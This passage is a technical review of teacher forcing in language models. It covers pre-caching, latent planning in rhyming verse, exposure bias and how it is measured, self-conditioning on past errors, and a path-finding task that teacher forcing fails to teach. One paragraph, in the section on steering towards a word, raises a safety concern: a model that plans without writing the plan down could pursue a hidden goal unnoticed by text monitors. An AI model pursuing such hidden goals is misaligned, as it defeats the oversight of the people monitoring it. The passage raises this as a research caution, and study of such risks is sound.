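They tested these ideas on two toy tasks in which the first half of each sequence is random. In the simpler task, the second half repeats the most frequent token from the first half. In the harder one, it repeats the token that most often followed "A". A two-layer model can solve the harder task by using its first layer to mark every token that follows an "A" and its second layer to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, and models without pre-caching never learned this task.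 In both tasks, models that lacked both pre-caching and parameter sharing had the weakest representations of the relevant feature during the random half, and restoring either one strengthened those representations.

The board game Othello provided a more realistic case. Earlier studies had found that a transformer trained only to predict legal moves builds a patchy internal picture of the board. Rofin and colleagues compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately. For the irrelevant squares, the direct influence over all of training was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7). The pre-cached influence was positive (0.6 to 3.1), and the shared influence was probably larger (2.9 to 9.9). So the model seems to track irrelevant squares partly because they may matter later, and partly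 because the same parameters track squares that matter now.

On simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues had found for GPT-2. Very small models reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This complicates the idea that pre-caching becomes important only in large models. But the two groups describe blocking the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues detach the earlier hidden states before the model converts them into the keys and values that attention reads, so later losses still train the conversion. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the conversion, which removes that training too. Their myopic models may therefore have had more trouble using information from earlier tokens, which could account for some of the gap. Myopic training did not noticeably harm the representation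 of syntax, such as parts of speech. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the original story a token was.

Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, because retraining a large model to trace its features would take too much compute. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and measured the ratio between the change in later predictions and the change in the next one. Features with unusually high or low ratios were more often related to code and other formal text. The ratio describes only the finished model, so it doesn't show how a feature arose during training.

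Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from a single hidden state. Features with a high ratio contributed less to these maps than other features did. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is a reason not to infer pre-caching just because a future token can be read early. But a pre-cached feature need not identify any particular upcoming token. For example, a count of open brackets would help a model many positions later without revealing the token five positions ahead.

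### Separating preparation from prediction

If each hidden state has to serve both the next prediction and later ones, the two uses may compete. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving each use its own hidden states. They insert a dummy token after every real one, and the model reads the real token at one step and predicts the next token at the dummy step. Later positions can read the hidden states of all earlier real tokens, but only those of the 64 most recent dummies. Gradients from losses at distant positions therefore train mainly the real-token states, so the dummy states can specialise in predicting the next token.

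This design beat a standard transformer at every size tested, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters. Its advantage in validation loss grew from 0.042 for the smallest model to 0.068 for the largest. Each training step took up to twice as long, but with the same total computation, the new design still did better once training had gone on long enough.

The extra step could have produced the improvement by itself, so Monea and colleagues also trained a control that had the same extra step but still used one hidden state for both jobs. The separated design beat this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. The benefit of separation was therefore roughly constant across sizes, and the advantage over the standard transformer grew because the extra computation helped larger models more. The benefit is close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found when GPT-2 no longer had to prepare for later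 tokens. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the data and methods differ, but both results suggest that competition between the two jobs harms models of this size only a little.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse can be used to test whether a model prepares a whole line ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about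 half of the poems they examined, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model is proprietary.

Results from open models have since been more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). Decoding the later word from the hidden states is not enough, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

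In their simplest test, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" if the model will say "accountant" next. They tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for the planned noun were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases where the model had failed.

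When writing a whole line of verse, the same models showed forward planning but little backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report both kinds of planning in all 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took lines that a model had written to complete a rhyming couplet, removed the last word, and asked the model to fill it in without seeing the couplet's first line. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. They could also change the rhyme, and the words leading up to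 it, by altering the model's hidden state at the last word of the first line.

But the model gets the sound it has to match from that word, so changing the word's hidden state is a little like changing the prompt. A model that only attended back to the word while choosing each new word would respond the same way. The line break is a better place to look for a stored plan because it has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

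Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that relying on probes can be misleading. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters or Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion, which continued to use the last word of the first line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made a similar replacement in models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

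A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model appears to store its plan at the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not, so size alone does not determine whether a model does this. A model that stores no plan there may still plan elsewhere. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not as a refutation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after pretraining, which may explain some of its planning. Maar and colleagues provide better evidence about teacher forcing because they also tested base models, which have not gone through instruction tuning. These models showed planning too, including the effect at the line break in the two Gemma models, though instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, drawing on research into tasks that teacher forcing fails to teach. If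 a model wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. They suspect that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs creates more pressure to plan, but they did not test this.

### Preparing for a word and steering towards it

Under teacher forcing, the loss on the article alone is enough to reward a model for choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming. The people who wrote the training data usually had a noun in mind when they chose the article, so a model that can predict the noun will predict the article better.

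Suppose 70% of the relevant texts continue with "an accountant" and 30% with "a bookkeeper", and the text after "a bookkeeper" is much harder to predict. As in the two-token example, the best probability for "an" under teacher forcing is still its true frequency, 0.7, and only credit through the output route would raise it above that.

The off-diagonal terms do not change this. They measure how later losses depend on earlier hidden states while the tokens stay fixed, so they contain no information about what would have followed a different article. A model with limited capacity may predict the article slightly less accurately to prepare for later words, but the gradient does not bias those errors towards articles with easier continuations.

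The rhyme experiments cannot detect such a tilt. They show that some models represent a coming word and use it to choose the words before it, but a model would need to do this both to predict accurately and to steer the text deliberately. Detecting steering would require comparing a model's probabilities with the frequencies in its training data, to check whether it gives too much probability to tokens that make later text easier to predict.

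Developers can also use either of the two routes without the other. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026), a method for training video generators, first lets the model generate its own context and then treats that context as a constant. Later losses can still train how the model stores the context in memory, but they assign no credit for generating it. Conversely, a developer could block gradients through past hidden states and still use REINFORCE to reward each token for what followed.

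Planning learned under teacher forcing matters for safety mostly because of the training that may follow. Hanna and Ameisen note that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting people who monitor its text, although they saw little complex planning in the models they studied. Teacher forcing does not reward a model for using this ability to influence its later inputs, but reinforcement learning can, and it usually starts from a model that has already learned to work towards a later word.

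## Measuring the harm done by exposure bias

A test of whether exposure bias harms a model has to vary only the source of the prefix. If the model predicts worse after 500 tokens of its own text than after 500 tokens of real text, the prefixes account for the difference. A decline in quality over a long output is much weaker evidence, because a long input or a task that gets harder as it goes on can cause the same decline.

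In theory, exposure bias can cause anything from no harm to errors that grow with the square of the text's length. For ordinary prose, the measured harm is much closer to the lower end of that range, but the harm can be severe when each step builds on the model's previous answer.

### Where the quadratic bound comes from

Behaviour cloning trains a system to copy an expert's choices in the situations the expert encountered. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is a case of behaviour cloning. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the choice, and the expert is whoever wrote the data.

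Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard worst case. Take an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and a learner that errs at step t with probability εₜ in the expert's situations. Call the average of these error rates ε, and let each of the T steps cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly the situations the expert would be in, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. At worst, that step and every later one then cost one unit more than they would have cost the expert. Therefore

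extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σₜ εₜ = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001, the learner makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per 100-step sequence in situations the expert's actions led to, but the bound allows up to 10 when the learner's own earlier actions determine the situations.

Some tasks do come close to this. Suppose every sequence repeats a single bit, and the learner copies the previous bit but flips it with probability ε. With correct prefixes, its error rate is just ε. When it runs freely, one flip makes every later bit wrong until another flip happens to undo it. The expected number of wrong bits is

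T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is the formula that Ross and colleagues quote from an earlier worst-case example by Kääriäinen. For the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.001, it gives 4.7 wrong bits instead of 0.1.

The bound assumes that each position has one right choice and that a mistake can spoil everything after it. Prose is rarely like this, since a writer can usually continue sensibly from an odd word. Ross and colleagues also prove a smaller bound for cases where recovery is possible. If one wrong choice adds at most u to the loss the expert would incur from there on, a learner with error rate ε in the situations its own choices lead to incurs at most uTε extra loss. When the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to length.

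### When the quadratic growth disappears

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given and does not account for how far training reduces it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in teacher forcing. Minimising this loss fits the distribution of whole sequences as well as that of single choices.

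Their proof for a deterministic expert relies on the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the prefixes, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The older argument bounds this probability by adding up T separate error rates, which can overstate it by a factor of T.

The resulting bound on the lost reward, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

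8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the largest possible total reward for a sequence, n is the number of training sequences and |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses between. The length T does not appear, but it can return through R if every step earns its own reward, or through |Π| if the model has separate parameters for each step:

| Growth of the bound with length T | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
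|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole sequence | None | T |
| A reward at every step | T | T² |

Transformers belong in the left-hand column. The result is weaker, however, for experts that vary their choices, as human writers do. With a reward at every step, the number of training sequences needed can still grow with T² unless each choice has only a limited effect on the total reward. Foster and colleagues prove that this worst case also applies to methods that query the expert in situations the learner reaches.

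The researchers tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow noticeably as episodes got longer. When a transformer had to close brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with the length of the string. The researchers attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network to handle longer strings.

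### When errors grow without exposure bias

All these guarantees assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data's distribution exactly, which is not safe to assume for models of human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when this assumption fails. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole sequences, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Even if the best available model has an error of ε², next-token training can select a model whose error is about Tε², capped at a constant.

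For example, suppose 99% of texts consist of 100 *a*'s and 1% consist of 100 *b*'s, and the model must draw each token independently with a fixed probability of *b*. If that probability were zero, the model would always write 100 *a*'s, which matches 99% of texts. Maximum likelihood training instead sets it to 0.01, the overall frequency of *b*. The model then writes 100 *a*'s only 37% of the time, and nearly all its other outputs mix *a* and *b*, which never happens in the data.

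The damage gets worse with length, but exposure bias can't be the cause, because this model's predictions don't depend on its prefix. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) confirms that this can happen even with infinite data and exact optimisation. Maximum likelihood can multiply the best available error by a factor proportional to length, with no difference between training prefixes and generated ones.

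Under these conditions, the quadratic growth can also return. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues bound the lost reward by 4R times the squared Hellinger distance. If R grows with T because every step earns a reward, and the squared distance grows with T because the model class is too limited, the bound grows with T².

Training on the model's own outputs does not necessarily solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses can amplify errors in proportion to the length of the sequence, even if it collects the expert's choices in situations the learner reaches. A different kind of estimator keeps the amplification constant, but it requires an impractical optimisation. They also show that, for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can in general keep the amplification below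 every fixed power of the length. This does not rule out growth much slower than proportional, such as the square root of the length.

### He and colleagues: small damage that does not grow

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared how well a model continues real text with how well it continues its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a large Wikipedia corpus. They gave it a 20-token prompt and a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, which was either real text or the model's own, and let it write 20 more tokens. They divided the score of the continuations after real prefixes by the score after generated ones. Exposure bias should push this ratio above 1, and if errors accumulate, the ratio should rise with prefix length.

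The BLEU ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, and the highest ratio on any of the five metrics for this model was 1.008. Shuffling the words of the real prefixes gave BLEU ratios of 1.06 for 20-token prefixes and 1.10 for 60-token ones, so the test could detect damage from a bad enough prefix.

These scores compare collections of text and do not check whether a continuation fits its own prefix. To test this fit, He and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so they used a 16-layer model's output as the data and trained a 4-layer model on it. The small model's error was 1.1% to 2.7% larger after its own prefixes than after prefixes from the 16-layer model, and the gap showed no upward trend as prefixes got longer. After shuffled prefixes, the error was almost 90% larger.

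Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated text that followed real prefixes 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality than text that followed generated ones, and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with the prefix. Part of the consistency gap probably arose because the generated prefixes were harder to continue.

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He and colleagues, 2021; first version 2019) suggests that models recover from bad prefixes. The researchers shuffled a prefix and let the model write for a while before measuring the damage, which faded as the model wrote more.

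A model can have a ratio near 1 and still write bad text. A model that ignores all context would pass the test, for example. ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, mostly did better after its own prefixes than after real ones, yet its developers acknowledged that it wrote worse text than a teacher-forced model. The ratio can also understate the damage. The 4-layer model was a poor copy of the model it learned from, so its errors were already large after real prefixes, and any extra error after its own prefixes was small by comparison.

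### Arora and colleagues: errors that accumulate

Arora and colleagues added up the errors over much longer texts. They used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution, and measured how far the ordinary 117-million-parameter GPT-2 diverged from it at each step. The divergence was the average of log(o/p), where o is the fine-tuned model's probability for a token and p is the ordinary model's. They gave the ordinary model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and had it extend each one into a text of up to 512 tokens.

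If GPT-2 has an average error of ε per token on reference text, l tokens should produce a total error of lε when errors do not accumulate. The excess error is the percentage by which the total on GPT-2's own text exceeds this. It rose almost linearly with length, so part of the total grew with the square of the length. It also depended heavily on how the software chose tokens:

| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error | Share of four-token runs that repeat |
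|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 sequences | 70% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |

The growth is far below the quadratic worst case, although Arora and colleagues call it "near-quadratic". For a text of 500 tokens, T²ε is 500 times Tε, an excess of 49,900%, but the measured excess never went much above 70%. Strictly, the T²ε bound doesn't apply to this measure, because it holds only if the loss at each step is at most 1, and log(o/p) has no upper limit.

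They also argue that perplexity does not capture the problem. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss on held-out text, so it measures performance only after real prefixes. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-token error on reference text, but only 0.40 with the accumulated error per token. The first correlation is expected, since in theory the two quantities differ only by a constant. The second supports their point that low perplexity does not rule out accumulated errors in long generated texts.

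### How the two results fit together

The way tokens were chosen explains only part of the disagreement, because Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39% even with ordinary sampling, the method He and colleagues mainly used. But Arora and colleagues used texts several times longer, and their measure weights errors differently. A single token to which GPT-2 assigns almost no probability can add a great deal to log(o/p), while the measures that He and colleagues used for next-token probabilities have a fixed maximum.

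Another problem is that the fine-tuned GPT-2 used as the reference model is unlikely to give reliable probabilities for the repetitive text that greedy decoding produces, since it too learned from ordinary prose. Wikipedia text is also not a sample of the ordinary GPT-2's training data, so the baseline does not exactly represent that model's training conditions.

The evidence is consistent with exposure bias doing little harm in short, sampled passages and more in long ones, especially when the model always picks likely tokens. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so neither gives a figure that applies to models in use today.

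*DistillLens* (2026), which trains a small model to match a larger one, applies the method of Arora and colleagues in this new setting, with the larger model as the reference. The choice of reference is less arbitrary here, because the training aims to match the larger model.

Schmidt's claim that exposure bias is a failure to generalise bears on both studies. Schmidt adds that the model fails by some measure other than likelihood, and researchers usually don't state which measure they mean. Held-out likelihood penalises a model equally for moving probability to a good sentence missing from the test set and for moving it to nonsense. Proposed remedies for exposure bias may therefore work as regularisers, techniques that help a model cope with unfamiliar input in general. Schmidt notes that the remedies reviewed also improved the likelihood of held-out text, which they would not need to do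 if they only fixed how the model handles its own prefixes.

So a better score after such a remedy does not show that exposure bias caused the original problem. The gap between real and generated prefixes would also have to narrow, ideally by more than it does with an ordinary regulariser.

Results for text may not carry over to other kinds of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop on every metric when a speech model works from its own audio tokens instead of the correct ones. The drop was larger for systems that predict several tokens at each time step, since any one of them can be wrong. But the correct tokens also reveal much of the clean recording the model is supposed to reconstruct, so some of the drop comes from losing that information.

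### The compounding-error argument

In a 2023 talk, the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun made a simpler and more sweeping argument against autoregressive language models. If each token has probability e of being wrong, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts, the probability that a sequence of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005% of the time.

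This argument assumes that there is no exposure bias, although people often cite the two together. Its formula keeps e constant, which means that the model does equally well whatever it has written so far. If exposure bias mattered, e would rise after a mistake.

The formula also assumes that any wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that later text depends much more on some tokens than on others, and that models can make small errors without losing the overall meaning. If only 100 tokens in a 10,000-token answer affected its correctness, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the answer would be correct about 90% of the time.

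Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to reach a more optimistic conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps without error with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps with a 50% chance of success. At 99.9% it can complete about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,931. Improvements that look negligible on a single-step test can therefore make much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments show that accuracy per step is not constant.

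### Models that copy their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running sum. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

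All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the small ones could already do a single step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so carrying an old error forward could not by itself explain the decline. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

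With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the group calls self-conditioning. Increasing model size solved only the problem of length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose.

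A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text uses its past answers as evidence of what comes next. When a list of sums written by a person has many mistakes, the rest of the list will probably have more. A self-conditioning model may therefore be accurately predicting how a flawed list would continue instead of giving the correct sum, which would explain why making it a better predictor doesn't help. In the original account of exposure bias, by contrast, the model fails because the prefix is unfamiliar.

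Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason, according to Sinha and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing a pattern to completing the task. Another is that earlier turns may influence the models less because the software removes their old reasoning from the input, and the models did not mention past answers in their new reasoning.

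The experiments do not settle which reason is right. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that the training matters. But removing the earlier history from an ordinary model's input reduced the effect, so some of the benefit is available without retraining. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly.

Written reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could reliably add more than six numbers at once without written reasoning. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models and the task is artificial, but the group also reports self-conditioning in agents tested on household, web-shopping and general-assistant tasks.

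Self-conditioning cannot explain why the models made their first error, because until then their history contained no errors. The horizon H counts only the steps before the first error, so it does not measure this effect, and neither does any evaluation that stops at the first error.

### Evidence from 2026

A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), shows that self-recovery has limits. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records one at a time and had to write an updated record count with each answer. It made no counting errors across 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count by 10 at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the exact count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

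He and colleagues found that models recovered because a model can resume good prose after a garbled passage without knowing what the passage should have said. When a model keeps a count, it has only its own last answer to work from, much like the repeated bit in the worst-case example. The harm from exposure bias therefore depends on whether the rest of the input lets the model notice and undo a mistake.

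The same experiment shows that other problems can easily be mistaken for accumulating errors. The model also had to flag records that it had seen before, and its error rate on this task rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the run to 0.011 in the second. But it did not become more likely to miss repeats of records it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The increase came from missed repeats of records seen much earlier, which could occur only late in the run, and from new records wrongly flagged as repeats. Serval studied only one small model in most of these tests, so the rates may not generalise.

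In larger agent tasks, accumulated errors are one of several causes of failure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. They used a language model to sort the failures into seven overlapping categories, one of which was the accumulation of past errors. As tasks got longer, planning and memory failures came to dominate.

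Newer models still perform worse on some long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds in which one event mechanically causes the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The benchmark does not isolate the cause of either decline, but the difference shows that the software around a model can affect how much its performance drops on longer sequences.

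Models can now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its largely software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

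The task horizons METR measured are hard to reconcile with LeCun's assumptions. If a model wrote a million tokens during a task and any wrong token were fatal, a 50% success rate would require fewer than one error per 1.4 million tokens. More plausibly, models make many mistakes and correct them. A coding agent, for example, can run its program and read the error message. METR's result shows that exposure bias has not kept autoregressive models from doing long pieces of work, but it doesn't show that exposure bias has disappeared, because it doesn't compare model-written prefixes with human-written ones.

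### Testing a particular model

A useful test compares the model's error rate at the next step after a correct history with its error rate after a history it produced itself. The two histories should be the same length and come from the same task, and the test should use positions where the next step can be scored. The decoding settings should match those the model will have in use. Greedy decoding and sampling need separate tests because they differed so much for GPT-2.

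The absolute difference matters more than the ratio. If the error rate is 2.0% after correct histories and 2.1% after the model's own, the model will make about one extra error in 1,000 steps, and fixing exposure bias would achieve little. If the rates are 0.1% and 2%, the model's own histories cause most of the errors. Repeating the comparison at several lengths shows whether the gap grows. If the error rate rises just as fast with length after correct histories, the cause is the input length or the task.

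In tasks like the running sum, where each answer depends on the last, a step should count as correct if it follows from what the model previously wrote. Otherwise a single early mistake makes every later step look like a new error. Inserting known mistakes and recording how long they last also helps, because a reliable model may make too few mistakes in ordinary runs to show whether it can recover from them.

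The true next-token probabilities for open-ended text are unknown, so measuring the harm requires a stronger model or human raters as a reference. Raters should judge the new passage before they see the prefix, as they did in the quality ratings by He and colleagues, so that a clumsy prefix does not lower the passage's score.

If the gap is large, removing old answers from the input or restating the correct state may take less work than retraining. If that isn't enough, training on the model's own outputs addresses the problem more directly. We can't tell from a small gap whether training credits outputs for their later effects.

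## Tasks that teacher forcing fails to teach

Apart from exposure bias, teacher forcing can leave a model unable to predict the next token even when the prefix is correct. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate this with a small path-finding puzzle. The argument that errors compound during generation assumes that training produces an accurate next-token predictor, but on this puzzle teacher forcing doesn't produce one.

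### A graph with one decision

The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a start node. A small version with two arms might be:

7 → 3 → 9 → 4

7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt lists the six edges in random order, followed by the start node, 7, and the goal, 8. The model has to write the path 7, 5, 1, 8. Only the first step, from 7 to either 3 or 5, is difficult, because the edges leaving the start node don't show which arm reaches the goal. Working backwards is easy, since 8 can only be reached from 1, and 1 only from 5. Every example has new random labels, so the model has to learn a general method.

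Under teacher forcing, the model predicts 5 from the prefix 7, then 1 from 7, 5, then 8 from 7, 5, 1. For the last two predictions, it only has to find the edge that starts at the latest node and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once a model has learned to copy, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero. If it guesses between the two arms, its loss on the first choice is ln 2, about 0.693. The later losses could in principle train the computation at the start node, since their gradients can reach it through the hidden states. But losses this close to zero produce almost no gradient.

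To check that models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node into the prefix. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the chosen arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. A small transformer given the correct first node completed paths of up to 40 nodes with very few errors, so compounding errors did not explain the failure.

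They conclude that such a model would fail even with any software that checks its answers and backtracks. This is too strong for the star graph, because a model that picks arms at random will find the right one after about as many attempts as there are arms, and checking whether a path ends at the goal is easy. The conclusion is more convincing for tasks with many such decisions, where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

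### Why the first choice is hard to learn

To choose 5, the model has to trace the path back from the goal before it writes anything. If one step of this calculation is wrong, the answer is usually no better than a guess, so getting the other steps right doesn't lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training must then search through combinations of operations. Ten candidate operations for each of four steps would give 10,000 combinations. The later nodes on the path are the intermediate results of the calculation and could have guided the search, but the model has already learned to predict them by copying.

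They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, with the rest of the path removed, and it still did no better than chance. Predicting the first node is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut does harm by removing the training signal that the later nodes would otherwise provide.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that the task that remains is at least as hard as learning parity, that is, telling whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Gradient-based training is known to be bad at this. But Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge a gap in the search argument. Every step back along the arm is the same operation, so a model biased toward reusing operations would have far fewer combinations to try.

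The correct method would lower the training loss on the first choice from 0.693 to zero, so it scores better under the teacher-forced objective. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) therefore attributes the failure to optimisation. A model with enough capacity is guaranteed to match the data's distribution only at the best possible parameters, which gradient descent may not find.

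### Hiding or reversing the answer

In teacherless training, the model receives the prompt followed by identical dummy tokens in place of the correct path, but the targets stay the same. The model cannot copy from the path, so it has to predict every node from the graph alone. It also receives dummy tokens at inference, so it predicts the whole path without reading any of its own outputs.

A simpler change keeps teacher forcing but reverses the path, so the model writes 8, 1, 5, 7. The model can then find each node from the previous one with a single lookup.

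Bachmann and Nagarajan compared the methods on 200,000 training graphs, using a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba. The test graphs had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs. The table gives the percentage of paths that were entirely correct. The node counts include the start node.

| Training | Model | 2 arms, 5 nodes each | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes |
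|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Teacher forcing | Small transformer | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Teacher forcing | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Teacher forcing | Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Teacherless | Small transformer | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
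| Reversed path | Small transformer | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Reversed path | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Reversed path | Mamba | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

The teacher-forced models fitted their training graphs perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Mamba also failed, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

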